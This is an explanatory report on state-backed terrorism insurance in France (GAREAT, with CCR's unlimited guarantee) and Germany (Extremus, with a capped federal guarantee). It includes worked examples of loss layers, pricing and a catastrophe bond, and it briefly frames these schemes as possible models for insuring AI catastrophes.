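# State-backed terrorism and extraordinary-risk insurance in France, Germany, Spain and Australia, and its use as a model for AI catastrophe cover

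## Why insurers withdrew terrorism cover and how a state-backed scheme is built

In a state-backed scheme for terrorism and other extraordinary risks, insurers, reinsurers and a government share losses that the private market would not carry alone. France's scheme, GAREAT, is a pool in which insurers combine a class of risk and share its losses. Germany's Extremus is an insurance company that sells terrorism policies in its own name. Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros is a public body that covers natural catastrophes as well as terrorism. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation is a statutory authority that insures insurers.

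People who work on artificial intelligence are now interested in these designs. An accident or attack involving an AI system could cause losses so severe that private insurers may decline to cover them. Some proposals therefore call for a state backstop, in which the government commits to covering losses above what private parties carry.

### The withdrawal of 2001 and 2002

Before 11 September 2001 most commercial property policies covered terrorism. American insurers thought the risk too small to charge for separately, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave five months after the attacks. GAO cited estimates of about $50 billion for insurers' losses at the World Trade Center (later counts were lower) and expected reinsurers to bear about two-thirds. Reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys against its own claims,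 allows a company to insure a skyscraper without risking all its capital on one building.

Reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover before insurers did. By December 2001 they had given notice that they would exclude terrorism from all new treaty reinsurance (standing contracts that cover a whole class of an insurer's policies) from 1 January 2002, according to the Australian Treasury's *Government Response To The Withdrawal Of Terrorism Insurance* (2001). Many existing reinsurance contracts expired that day. The Congressional Research Service (2002) put the share in the United States at about 70%. GAO could not confirm the figure, but its industry sources agreed that it was a majority.

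Insurers dropped terrorism cover more slowly than reinsurers did. American regulators do not control the terms of reinsurance contracts, but in most states they had to approve new exclusions in ordinary policies, at least for small and medium-sized customers. Policies also expire throughout the year, and insurers generally had to give 30 to 60 days' notice of a change. An insurer could therefore hold terrorism risk for as long as a year after its reinsurer had dropped it. GAO reported that 45 states had approved a standard exclusion by 22 February 2002, because regulators worried that insurers without reinsurance might fail. However, nearly all states barred terrorism exclusions from workers' compensation, and about 30 required insurers to pay for fire damage whatever caused the fire.

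Insurers withdrew cover in Australia too. In early 2002 an association of risk managers surveyed its members. More than 40% of companies had lost terrorism cover on policies renewed since the attacks, and insurers had told 64% of those still waiting to renew that they would lose it too, according to the Australian Treasury's *Terrorism Insurance Amendment Regulations 2007 (No. 1)* (2007). By the middle of that year, consultants to the government found virtually no terrorism cover on sale for commercial property. The government worried most that banks might refuse to finance buildings that nobody would insure. The Treasurer cited a survey that found US$15.5 billion of construction projects suspended in the United States. GAO was more cautious, describing the economic damage as real in some sectors but still unclear in size. The German market also failed to offer workable cover, and Extremus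 was set up in response, according to its chief executive, Jörg Stapf, in WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a broker's survey of such schemes.

Spain is the exception because its scheme, the Consorcio, was nearly half a century old when reinsurers dropped terrorism cover in 2001. *Insurance Compensation Consortium*, a short history by the Spanish insurer MAPFRE, traces it to a riot-damage fund that dates from 1941, just after the Civil War. That fund later paid for damage from city fires and the explosion of a navy powder magazine in Cádiz. Soriano Clavero recounts in the Consorcio's own journal that a 1944 decree created a fund for catastrophic property damage, and that a law of December 1954 merged it with an accident fund to form the present body.

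### Why the risk was hard to carry

Ordinary insurance works because claims are mostly independent. One driver's crash does not cause another's, so the average claim over many policies is predictable. A large attack can cause claims on hundreds of neighbouring policies at once, across several kinds of insurance such as property, workers' compensation and business interruption, which covers income lost when a business cannot operate.

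A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take *n* policies whose claims each have a standard deviation σ, with a correlation ρ between any two of them. The standard deviation of the average claim is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If each claim has a standard deviation (σ) of 100 and the insurer sells 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of the average claim is 1 when claims are independent. A correlation of just 0.1 between claims raises it to about 32, and selling more policies barely reduces it because the correlation stays the same. The insurer has to hold capital against that variation and charge customers for it. Schernberg (2026) adds in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* that uncertainty raises the price further, since investors want compensation for losses they cannot predict.

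Terrorism risk was also very uncertain. Insurers told GAO that they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how large they would be, because there had been too few large attacks to learn from. Stapf told WTW that even long-run trends are of limited use because the probability of an attack, unlike that of a natural catastrophe, changes with international relations. OECD's *Terrorism risk insurance* also lists the choice of target among the things insurers cannot foresee.

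It is less clear how much of the withdrawal came from the nature of terrorism and how much from a shortage of capital. GAO relied largely on accounts from industry participants and regulators, and insurers had an interest in federal help. The Australian Treasury also blamed a decade of costly natural disasters and a fall in share prices, which had already reduced reinsurers' capital. Capital can be rebuilt, and by 2006 the broker Aon saw a substantial market in stand-alone terrorism policies. Australia had set up its scheme as a temporary measure, with a review at least every three years. Terrorism remains hard to forecast, however, and Schernberg finds that temporary state guarantees often become permanent.

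### The parts of a scheme

In a state-backed scheme, several parties pay for losses in order. The policyholder pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible. The insurer then pays its retention, the part of the loss it bears before others pay. (A scheme can also have a retention in this sense.) Above that is a shared or reinsured layer. A layer is a band of losses, between a lower and an upper amount, that one party or group carries. The money for this layer may come from insurers jointly, from private reinsurers, or from a fund the scheme has built up from premiums in years with few claims. The top layer is the state guarantee, the state's promise to pay, or to fund the scheme, once the layers below have run out.

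The guarantee may be capped or unlimited. If it is capped, policyholders bear any losses above the cap. This is why the Australian Treasury listed policyholders twice when it described the layers of Australia's scheme, at the bottom and at the top.

Cession is when an insurer passes a risk, with part of its premium, to a reinsurer or scheme. Retrocession is reinsurance that a reinsurer buys, and here it means the cover bought by a scheme that reinsures insurers. Extremus sells policies directly, so it buys ordinary reinsurance.

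Schernberg explains the order of the layers by cost. Insurers handle small, frequent claims cheaply because they know their customers. Reinsurers can spread rare, large losses across the world. For the very worst losses, private capital is too expensive or unavailable, and state backing costs less. Once the state caps an insurer's losses, the insurer needs less capital and can sell more cover. As the scheme's fund grows, the state can limit its guarantee to increasingly rare events.

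State backing may be less cheap than it looks. Part of the saving is a transfer from taxpayers, who carry the risk at a discount unless the scheme pays a proper fee. Schernberg replies that taxpayers also pay for relief after uninsured disasters, so the fair comparison is between two ways of using public money. Her employer, the Geneva Association, is a body of insurance chief executives, whose companies gain when a government takes the top layer of losses and leaves them the rest. Governments sometimes charge for their backing. Britain's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, has paid the Treasury more than £2 billion for a guarantee that it has never used, whereas the American programme collects nothing in advance and recovers money from policyholders after an attack.

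Deciding the level of loss at which the state guarantee starts also takes judgement. If it starts too low, the state takes business that private insurers would have written, but if it starts above the most they can cover, the losses in between are uninsured.

### What a layer pays

Two numbers define a layer: its attachment, the loss at which it begins to pay, and its limit, the most it will pay. On a loss *L* it pays

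min(max(*L* − attachment, 0), limit).

A layer pays the loss minus the attachment, but never less than zero or more than the limit. Reinsurers write the limit and attachment together as, for instance, "£400,000 excess of £100,000", the notation in *GIM8080*, a page of guidance from HMRC, the British tax authority. An unlimited guarantee pays max(*L* − attachment, 0), where *L* is the loss. *The Mathematics of Excess Losses* (Halliwell, 2021) defines the loss above a retention in the same way.

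Suppose an attack causes €2,500 million of damage to insured property and the state guarantee covers up to €3,000 million of losses above €1,000 million. The state pays min(max(2,500 − 1,000, 0), 3,000), which is €1,500 million. The table also shows the other layers, along with a smaller and a larger loss. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity all the policyholders' deductibles form a single band.

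| Who pays (€ million) | Band of losses | Loss of 600 | Loss of 2,500 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders, through deductibles | 0 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Insurers, through retentions | 50 to 200 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Shared or reinsured layer | 200 to 1,000 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| State guarantee | 1,000 to 4,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Policyholders again, above the cap | over 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

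With an unlimited guarantee the last row would disappear, and the state would pay €4,000 million of the largest loss.

The contract must specify whether *L* is the loss from one event or from a whole year. Two attacks of €150 million each would not reach the shared layer if the scheme counts them separately. If it adds them together, the loss is €300 million and the layer pays €100 million.

The formula also shows why pricing is difficult. A layer's average payment is the area under the curve of P(*L* > *x*), the probability that the loss exceeds *x*, between the bottom and top of the layer. For the state's layer, this depends on the probability of losses above €1,000 million, of which there is almost no experience. Insurers in 2002 had no good way to tell whether the annual chance of a loss reaching this layer was one in 100 or one in 1,000. If every such loss used up the layer, its expected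 cost would be €30 million a year at the first probability and €3 million at the second.

### Who must do what

People often call a scheme compulsory without saying which of three separate requirements they mean: that the policy include the cover, that the insurer cede the risk to the scheme, or that the customer buy insurance at all.

By law, anyone who buys property insurance in France or Spain also gets terrorism and natural-catastrophe cover and cannot decline it. Australian law overrides terrorism exclusions in commercial property policies once the Treasurer has declared a terrorist incident. A weaker rule requires insurers to offer the cover but lets customers refuse it. Schernberg reports that 89% of policyholders refuse the earthquake cover that Californian insurers must offer, while the bundled catastrophe schemes in France and Spain have coverage rates of roughly 90 to 95%. Bundling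 may not explain the whole difference, since those two schemes also hold prices down for people in high-risk areas.

A country can require insurers to cover terrorism without requiring them to cede the risk to a scheme. In France, GAREAT's members must cede their larger policies. In Australia, insurers can choose whether to reinsure with the scheme, as the Australian Treasury's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) announced from the start, but according to Schernberg an insurer that joins must cede all its eligible policies.

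The law rarely requires customers to buy insurance. French tenants must insure their homes, and Türkiye requires earthquake cover, although weak enforcement leaves 40% of eligible households without it. Where insurance is optional, bundling cover with other policies does not protect owners who have no policy. In Germany, customers decide whether to buy terrorism cover.

Most of this compulsion is meant to prevent adverse selection, the tendency of those most at risk to buy cover, or of insurers to cede only their worst risks. If a scheme insures 100 office towers with an expected loss of 9 each and 900 warehouses with an expected loss of 1 each, a uniform premium of 1.8 covers the total expected loss. But warehouse owners who see that they are paying more than their expected loss will leave, and once they all have, tower owners must pay 9. The Australian Treasury chose universal cover partly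 so that the scheme would not end up insuring only high-risk buildings. Charging each owner the building's own expected loss would also keep the warehouses in, provided somebody can estimate that loss and the tower owners can afford it.

Making cover compulsory does not cure moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An owner with full cover has less reason to pay for barriers and guards, and an insurer that cedes all its risk has less reason to inspect. Deductibles and retentions help because they leave each party with part of the loss. The better evidence of moral hazard comes from flood insurance. Schernberg notes that after Britain's Flood Re began to subsidise cover in 2016, homeowners made less use of government programmes to protect their houses, and property values in high-risk zones rose. The effect is probably weaker for terrorism, since an owner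 can do little about whether an attacker picks the city, though they can do a lot to limit damage to the building.

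## France: GAREAT and its unlimited state guarantee

French insurers could not drop terrorism cover when their reinsurers did, because a law of 9 September 1986, passed amid a wave of bombings, required every insurer that covered property in France against fire to cover it against terrorism too. *2015 compulsory GAREAT large risk pool* (Gurney, 2014) explained the rule, now article L126-2 of the Insurance Code, to firms at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The rule also applies to policies for damage to motor vehicles, and any clause that excludes terrorism has no effect. A second article, R126-2, stops insurers from weakening the cover by setting a different deductible or limit for terrorism than for fire.

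Besides repairs, the obligation covers financial losses that result from the damage, business interruption where the policy covers it, and the cost of decontaminating the building, according to Satec's *GAREAT Insurance Pool TERRORIST RISKS in France* (2021), a broker's summary of a brochure by the state reinsurer. Since 2006 the law has also required cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Later in 2006, after heavy lobbying, the government exempted most marine and aviation insurance. Companies insuring very large sites may agree to a lower limit for terrorism, subject to conditions.

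### How insurers and the state built the scheme

In the autumn of 2001 this law left French insurers exposed because reinsurers were excluding terrorism. An insurer that kept selling fire policies would carry the terrorism risk without reinsurance, and could avoid it only by refusing to insure property at all. On 21 September an explosion at the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse, whose cause was not yet known, added to the fear of attacks. Insurance Times reported that France's biggest commercial insurers were threatening to leave the commercial market unless the government let its own reinsurer take on terrorism risk.

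The government gave way, and the Treasury and insurers signed an agreement on 10 December 2001. The state already reinsured natural catastrophes through the Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), which it wholly owns. GAREAT began work on 1 January 2002. AMRAE's *GAREAT* (2019), a technical note from the French association of corporate risk managers, calls it the first terrorism pool that any country created after 11 September. The parties set it up for one year, to give insurers time to find their own solutions. They renewed it for another year, then for three, and it is still running.

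GAREAT is a non-profit grouping that carries no risk itself. It buys reinsurance on behalf of its member insurers, who are jointly liable for the losses they share. CCR, a separate body, reinsures those members without limit once losses pass an agreed threshold, and the state guarantees CCR. CCR records its terrorism premiums and claims in a separate account, according to French Business Law's *Article A431-6 of the French Insurance Code*, and an agreement with the finance minister sets the conditions for calling on the state. The Treasury therefore does not automatically pay when a loss reaches CCR.

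GAREAT can pay without a minister first declaring an attack, because the scheme uses the criminal-law definition of terrorism. However, WTW notes that the state must agree above a certain level of loss.

### Large risks, layer by layer

GAREAT has one section for large risks (policies with a sum insured of €20 million or more) and another for smaller ones. The large-risks section adds up its members' losses over each year rather than for each attack.

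Members pay the first €500 million in proportion to the premium each has ceded, regardless of which member insured the building that was attacked. In Gurney's example, Lloyd's supplies 3% of all the premium, so it pays €15 million of a €500 million loss. A syndicate (one of the separate underwriting businesses that make up Lloyd's) that supplies 5% of the Lloyd's premium then pays €750,000 of that share.

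International reinsurers (€2.2 billion) and a catastrophe bond (€100 million) cover the next €2.3 billion. CCR pays everything above €2.8 billion. The table applies these layers to three invented annual losses, after policyholders' deductibles.

| Who pays (€ million) | Band of losses | Loss of 620 | Loss of 2,000 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 0 to 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Catastrophe bond | half of 500 to 700 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
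| Private reinsurers | half of 500 to 700, then all to 2,800 | 60 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| CCR, with the state guarantee | over 2,800, no limit | 0 | 0 | 2,200 |

CCR's guarantee has no monetary limit, but it applies only to the cover that article L126-2 makes compulsory. Members can also cede some other policies to GAREAT, such as those on railway rolling stock or on shortages caused by a supplier's loss. The private layers cover those policies, but the members bear any losses above €2.8 billion themselves. According to Satec, CCR starts to pay only when claims on compulsory cover have used up the whole private programme.

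CCR now takes over at €2.8 billion, a threshold 40% higher than in 2010 before adjusting for inflation. The threshold was €2.2 billion in 2009 and fell to €2.0 billion in 2010, according to Lloyd's. In 2010 GAREAT also raised the entry point for its large-risks section from €6 million to €20 million, so the section held fewer policies. By 2015 CCR's threshold had reached €2.42 billion, and the members' own layer had grown from €400 million to €500 million. The Treasury and the insurers' association negotiate the threshold for several years at a time, according to GAREAT's *Historical background*.

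CCR also used to reinsure part of GAREAT's private programme, below the state guarantee, through its commercial business, so a state-owned company supplied some of the money in the private layers. CCR sold its last shares in that business, by then called Arundo Re, in July 2025, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)*.

### How the Athéna I bond works

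GAREAT's catastrophe bond dates only from December 2024. Gallin (2024) reported in *French terror risk pool GAREAT diversifies sources of reinsurance with first catastrophe* that GAREAT wanted to widen its sources of reinsurance capital. In a catastrophe bond, investors take the place of a reinsurer. A company created for the purpose, here Athéna I Reinsurance DAC in Ireland, sells them notes and holds their money as security. GAREAT pays the company a premium, which goes to the investors as part of their interest. The investors get their money back when the bond ends unless losses reach an agreed level, in which case GAREAT takes some or all of it. Because the company already holds the cash, GAREAT does not have to worry that a reinsurer might fail after a catastrophe.

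Artemis' *Athéna I Reinsurance DAC*, a trade publication's record of the deal that draws partly on unnamed sources, gives the terms. The bond covers €100 million of the €200 million band between €500 million and €700 million, which is half. On an annual loss of *L* million euros it therefore pays

½ × min(max(*L* − 500, 0), 200).

In the first column of the table, a loss of €620 million exceeds the bottom of the band by €120 million, so the bond pays €60 million. The payment depends on GAREAT's actual losses. Some catastrophe bonds pay according to an index instead, which can leave the buyer with too little. The cover runs for three one-year periods from January 2025. Artemis gives the end date as 2028, but three years would end in December 2027.

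The bond's price offers rare evidence of what private investors charge for terrorism risk. The modelling behind the deal put the chance of a year with losses above €500 million at 1.14%, or about one in 88, and the bond's average loss at 0.98% of its value a year. The two figures are close because, in the model, a year bad enough to reach the band uses 86% of it on average. Investors asked for 5.25% a year, so GAREAT pays €5.25 million annually, more than five times the €980,000 expected loss it transfers.

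Part of that margin pays investors for locking up money they could lose entirely. Part of it probably reflects doubt about the model, since GAREAT has never had a loss close to €500 million. If the annual chance had been 1.14% throughout, GAREAT would have had about a 76% chance of avoiding such a loss in its first 24 years, so its record does not show whether the model is right. A thin market may also have raised the price. Athéna I was only the third terrorism catastrophe bond ever sold, after two for Britain's Pool Re, and many funds could not buy it because they invest only in natural-catastrophe risk, according to Artemis' *French terror pool GAREAT sponsoring €100m Athéna I Re catastrophe bond*.

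### Small and medium risks

The section for policies below €20 million has a similar layered structure. Members share the first €50 million of a year's losses, reinsurers pay the next €600 million, and members pay the final layer of about €179 million, so the programme ends at €829 million.

CCR pays before the private reinsurers do. Until 2012 each insurer negotiated its own unlimited treaty with CCR. The state then required a threshold of at least €20 million for each treaty holder, which was too high for many small insurers. GAREAT responded by sorting its members into groups whose combined thresholds reach the minimum. The provisional plan for 2015 had 11 groups. When a group's losses for the year exceed its threshold, CCR pays the excess. The losses below the threshold go into the pool with those the other groups have kept, and the members and private reinsurers share the total. GAREAT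 therefore describes CCR's treaty as a protection for the private programme. In the large-risks section, by contrast, CCR's cover sits above the private programme.

Each member's threshold depends on the size and type of its business. Gurney gives the formula for 2015:

threshold = 20% of premiums on policies below €6 million + 50% of premiums on policies from €6 million to €20 million + 2% of motor-damage premiums.

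For example, a group that collects €80 million on small policies, €20 million on medium ones and €50 million on motor damage has a threshold of 16 + 10 + 1, or €27 million. If a bomb in a shopping street costs the group €100 million, CCR pays €73 million and the pool covers the remaining €27 million. If no other group has a loss that year, the members share the full €27 million and the private reinsurers pay nothing.

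The same €100 million of damage to large buildings would cost CCR nothing, because members of the large-risks section pay the first €500 million. So the usual description of the French scheme, that the state steps in only after billions in private losses, is accurate only for large risks.

### Why insurers cede large risks and keep small ones

Insurers cede about 95% of France's large risks to GAREAT but only about 14% of its small and medium ones. No statute requires them to cede either kind. Article L126-2 obliges insurers to sell terrorism cover but lets them decide how to reinsure it. France Assureurs, the insurers' association, requires its members to cede large risks to GAREAT as a condition of membership. An insurer outside the association must still join GAREAT to get CCR's unlimited cover for large risks.

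In practice, insurers have little choice but to join GAREAT. Without it, they would still owe terrorism cover on every fire policy, including cover for a nuclear attack, but would have no state guarantee. Lloyd's lets its syndicates opt out of the large-risks section for a year, but those that do must stop writing the French business to which the law applies.

Members must also cede all their eligible large commercial risks, which prevents adverse selection. GAREAT charges the same in central Paris as in the countryside, so members with a choice would cede mainly their Paris buildings. Ceding wealthy individuals' homes and contents above €20 million is optional, but an insurer that cedes one must cede the whole category.

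Insurers can reinsure smaller risks outside GAREAT, because ordinary reinsurers are willing to include them in their general treaties. A thousand shops and houses spread across France are much less likely to suffer one enormous loss than a single office district. AMRAE found that, around 2010, large insurers preferred to negotiate directly with their reinsurers, while GAREAT's optional section attracted mainly small companies, mutuals and insurers owned by banks. The section then held about 15% of the market, and its share has barely changed since.

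The remaining 86% of small and medium risks can still have state backing. CCR has offered insurers unlimited guaranteed cover for these risks since 2006, according to Satec, and an insurer can hold this cover without using the pool. Insurers that choose the pool must bring in their whole portfolio.

### What the cover costs

A French company pays for terrorism cover as part of its property premium, and its insurer decides how much to charge. GAREAT sets only the price the insurer pays for reinsurance. For large risks, this price is a percentage of the property-damage premium. The percentage depends on the sum insured, except for nuclear sites, which have a single rate.

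GAREAT's public explanation of the method gives no percentages, but AMRAE recorded the rates charged around 2010. GAREAT charged 12% of the property premium for sums insured between €20 million and €50 million, and 18% between €50 million and €750 million. It priced larger sums case by case. For a factory insured for €70 million at a property premium of €100,000, the insurer owed GAREAT €18,000. The customer could pay more, because the insurer could add a margin and the state taxed the premium.

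A company could reduce this by accepting a lower limit for terrorism, though never below €20 million. The discount was

0.25 × (1 − terrorism limit / property limit).

If the factory's owner cut terrorism cover from €70 million to €20 million, the formula gave a discount of 17.9%, or about €3,200. AMRAE calculated only €2,700 because it used €50 million instead of the €70 million in its own example. The association, whose members are the customers, called the saving derisory for giving up more than two-thirds of the cover. That comparison is a little unfair to GAREAT, because most attacks that damage a factory do not destroy it, so the first €20 million of cover is much more likely to pay out than the last €50 million. It is harder to say whether the first €20 million accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected cost, as the discount implies.

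Location did not affect the price. AMRAE points out that cover for a chemical plant in the industrial corridor near Lyon, an obvious target, cost the same as cover for an identical plant in open country. Owners in safer places therefore subsidised owners in more dangerous ones. AMRAE links this to the French principle of national solidarity after catastrophes, which some other countries have not adopted. Because the charge is based on the property premium, terrorism cover for a sawmill, which burns easily, costs more than cover for an office tower of the same value, even though a terrorist is more likely to choose the tower.

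GAREAT charged far less for smaller risks. In 2015 the rate for policies insuring less than €6 million was 0.8% of premium for homes and other personal property and 1.2% for businesses. For policies between €6 million and €20 million it was 4%. GAREAT's board decides each year what share of these amounts to collect from members, and in 2014 it collected 70%.

### Where the premium goes

GAREAT spends less than half of its premium on reinsurance from private reinsurers and CCR. After paying claims and its own costs, it returns the rest to the insurers. In a year without losses, they get back more than €9,000 of the factory's €18,000, minus running costs. Repayment can take some time because GAREAT keeps each year's accounts open for three years.

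This leaves GAREAT, unusually among state-backed schemes, without a fund that grows in quiet years, so its members must cover the first €500 million of a bad year's losses themselves. According to WTW, members can choose to put the returned premium into an equalisation reserve (money set aside in good years for rare large losses). Lloyd's told its syndicates to hold their refunds for future terrorism losses in France. It also recorded that the state had at one time required members to keep 9% of three of the reinsured layers themselves in exchange for the right to build such reserves.

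Returning the money lets insurers invest it and avoids the need to manage a large fund and protect it from politicians. But it also means that, after 24 quiet years, GAREAT has no more capacity to pay claims than it had at the start. Without a growing fund to cover more of the losses, the state can reduce its exposure only if members agree to keep more risk or reinsurers agree to sell more cover.

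CCR, by contrast, builds reserves. French Business Law's *Article R431-16-4* requires a separate reserve for each class of business that the state guarantees. Terrorism cover brought in 4.6% of CCR's €1.878 billion in premiums in 2025, or about €86 million, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026). The 2024 figures in Atlas Magazine's *CCR* (2025) work out at about €84 million. These amounts are for all the terrorism cover that CCR sells, including cover for small and medium risks.

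CCR then pays the state for its guarantee, at a price set in their agreement. For natural catastrophes, it pays 10.8% of its premiums, according to *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026) by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. That report does not deal with terrorism, for which the rate may differ. If the rate were the same, the state would have received about €9 million for the terrorism guarantee in 2025.

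### Claims so far, and the victims' fund

GAREAT's losses since 2002 total €35.2 million, including reserves for unpaid claims. The scheme collected close to €200 million in premiums in 2014 alone. The large-risks section accounts for €32.6 million of the losses. Most claims in the smaller section came from minor attacks by regional or national groups. The most recent was for a villa blown up in Corsica in October 2023.

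GAREAT's members have never come close to needing CCR. Their own layer in the large-risks section is more than 15 times that section's total losses to date. The smaller section has lost €2.7 million in total, well below the €20 million at which CCR could start paying for even one group.

France has this record despite suffering some of Europe's worst terrorist attacks because GAREAT pays only when property is damaged. The shootings and bombings in Paris in November 2015 and the lorry attack in Nice in July 2016 killed more than 200 people but did little damage to buildings. The Fonds de Garantie des Victimes (FGTI), a public fund that France created after the bombings of the mid-1980s, paid compensation for the dead and injured.

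The fund compensates anyone injured by a terrorist act on French territory, whatever their nationality and whether or not they are insured. A charge on property insurance policies finances it, so French property owners pay for terrorism cover twice, once for damage to their buildings and once for injuries to anyone. Neither GAREAT nor the fund compensates a hotel that loses guests because an attack has frightened tourists away, since the hotel's building is intact and nobody there has been hurt.

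### The taxpayer's exposure

The French state's guarantee is unlimited, and nobody can estimate how much it might have to pay. The guarantee covers nuclear and biological attacks, and in the worst case payment would fall due while the government was also facing the disaster's other costs. WTW responds that France uses as much private reinsurance as possible before the state pays. In the large-risks section, members, reinsurers and investors must all lose their full share before CCR pays anything.

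The private layers make it much less likely that the state will have to pay, but do little to limit the amount if it does. They would cover 56% of a €5 billion loss but only 14% of a €20 billion loss. They also don't protect the state against an attack on smaller properties, where CCR can start paying at €20 million, although CCR's own premiums and reserves offer some protection.

Those premiums look less inadequate than one might expect. Under the Athéna I model, the chance of a year with more than €500 million of losses is 1.14%, and the chance of passing €2.8 billion must be lower. Even if the second chance were also 1.14%, CCR would have to pay more than about €7.5 billion on average in such years before €86 million a year became too little. This rough calculation ignores the smaller section and relies on a model that no large attack has tested. It could also be badly wrong about a nuclear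 attack, which is very unlikely but would cause enormous damage.

If the state capped its guarantee, insurers would bear the losses above the cap, because Article L126-2 would still oblige them to pay claims in full. In some other countries, policyholders would bear that excess. French insurers would again have reason to leave the market, as they threatened to do in 2001. To cap its own exposure, the state would have to cap insurers' obligations as well, and some owners would then lose cover that they now have by law.

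Neither change appears to be under way. GAREAT told WTW for its 2026 survey that it was not considering any new cover or extensions.

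## Germany: Extremus, a voluntary insurer with a capped guarantee

Until reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, most German commercial policies included it at no extra charge. German law does not oblige insurers to cover terrorism, so they could withdraw too. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2005), in *Terrorism Risk Coverage in the Post-9/11 Era*, report that many insurers then excluded it from policies with a sum insured above €25 million, while others sold limited cover for an extra premium. After six months of talks with the insurers' association, the GDV, the government announced in April 2002 that it would back a new company with a limited guarantee. Sixteen insurers and reinsurers founded Extremus that September, according to Insurance Journal, although WTW counts 17. It opened for business on 1 November.

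Unlike most state-backed schemes, Extremus sells directly to customers. Terrorism cover is voluntary, and a company that wants it keeps its ordinary property policy and buys a second policy from Extremus for damage and business interruption caused by terrorists.

Extremus is legally an ordinary insurer, but a federal guarantee supplies 70% of the money it could pay out in a year, and the finance ministry must approve any change to how it works. When WTW asked how customers gain access to the German scheme, it was told that "there is no scheme" and that Extremus is a regular insurance company.

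A company with separate property and terrorism policies may have trouble getting paid when nobody knows who started a fire. The property insurer may refuse to pay because it suspects terrorism, while Extremus pays only if the attackers had a political, religious, ethnic or ideological purpose. Jörg Stapf, the chief executive of Extremus, told WTW that attacks linked to foreign states are often hard to attribute. French companies face less of this risk because one policy has to cover fires whether or not terrorists started them.

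### The layers and the annual limit

Extremus pays the first €30 million of a year's claims. Reinsurers, including some of Extremus's shareholders, pay the next €2.5 billion, and the federal guarantee covers €5.98 billion above that. The three layers total €8.51 billion. The table applies them to three hypothetical annual losses, after customers' deductibles.

| Who pays (€ million) | Band of losses | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 4,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
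|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremus | 0 to 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Private reinsurers | 30 to 2,530 | 970 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Federal guarantee | 2,530 to 8,510 | 0 | 1,470 | 5,980 |
| Customers, above the cap | over 8,510 | 0 | 0 | 1,490 |

Michel-Kerjan and Pedell explain that the government could not have offered an unlimited guarantee like the French one because German law requires the federal budget to account for the state's liabilities and restricts new debt.

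Extremus also pays no client more than €1.5 billion a year. A group with €25 billion of insured property can therefore cover only 6% of it against terrorism. This may be enough for a company with many scattered sites, since one attack is unlikely to damage them all, but a company with most of its value in a single industrial complex could lose much more than €1.5 billion in one attack. Six clients claiming the maximum would exhaust the year's €8.51 billion.

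The €8.51 billion has to cover the whole year, so a company's payout can depend on earlier attacks on other companies. Suppose an attack in March causes €6 billion of insured losses and another in October causes €4 billion. If Extremus has already paid the March claims in full, it has €2.51 billion left for the October claimants, or about 63 cents per euro of insured loss. If it instead divides the money among all claimants in proportion to their losses, everyone gets about 85 cents per euro. But Extremus could not calculate that share until it knew the year's total losses, so the March claimants would have to wait for part of their money. The Dutch terrorism pool, which has an annual limit of €1 billion, divides the money this way, according to WTW.

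Michel-Kerjan and Pedell expected Extremus would probably have to declare insolvency if a year's losses exceeded its capacity. Its shareholders have limited liability, so customers would bear the remaining losses. They also thought such a disaster would reopen the political argument over who should pay. The cap is therefore legally binding, but a government facing bankrupt employers after an attack might still decide to spend more.

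### What customers pay, and what the state receives

In its early years Extremus published a few sample prices, which Michel-Kerjan and Pedell reproduce. Customers chose how much terrorism cover to buy, up to their sum insured or the €1.5 billion limit.

| Sum insured (€ million) | Terrorism cover chosen (€ million) | Annual premium (€) | Premium per €1,000 of cover (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6,250 | 0.63 |
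| 50 | 50 | 12,500 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 50 | 63,806 | 1.28 |
| 200 | 100 | 84,038 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 200 | 120,000 | 0.60 |

A German company with a sum insured of €200 million could cut its premium by 47% by giving up three-quarters of its cover and keeping the first €50 million. That first €50 million cost more than the other €150 million because it was the most likely to be paid out. The French factory in AMRAE's example saved only about 18% by giving up slightly less than three-quarters of its cover.

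Full cover for €200 million of property cost almost ten times as much as full cover for €50 million. Extremus presumably charged large companies a higher rate because their sites are more likely targets, and because one big loss does more damage to an insurer than several small ones.

At that time Extremus, like GAREAT, charged the same whatever the location or industry. It also gave no discount to customers who improved their security. According to WTW, it now sets prices by risk class and location. Pricing by risk matters more in Germany than in France because German customers can leave, and a flat price gives owners in safer places a reason to leave. But attacks are so hard to forecast that the price differences must rest partly on judgement.

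The federal government received 9% of the premiums in the first year. On 2003 premium income of just over €100 million, this would come to about €9 million for a guarantee then worth €10 billion. The fee would cover the expected cost only if losses used up the whole guarantee less than about once in 1,100 years, even ignoring years in which the state would pay part of it. Nobody knows whether losses that large are that rare. The French state was to receive nearly 10% of GAREAT's premiums, or about €26 million in 2004, for an unlimited guarantee.

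### Fewer customers than anyone expected

Extremus had far fewer customers than its founders had planned. Premium rates jumped after the 2001 attacks, and some forecasts put its annual income at €500 million or more. Insurance Journal reported at the launch that the company needed about €300 million to cover its costs. Extremus took in just over €100 million in 2003, which remains its best year, and by August 2004 its annual premium income had fallen to €77 million. The 12 largest contracts supplied more than half of the premium.

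Insurance Post reported at Extremus's launch that its shareholders, who included Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, were already warning of circumstances in which they would shut it down. They later agreed to continue although the company had missed its first premium targets, according to Insurance Post's *German terrorism insurer stays in business*. The finance ministry indicated that it might end the guarantee after 2005 unless demand rose.

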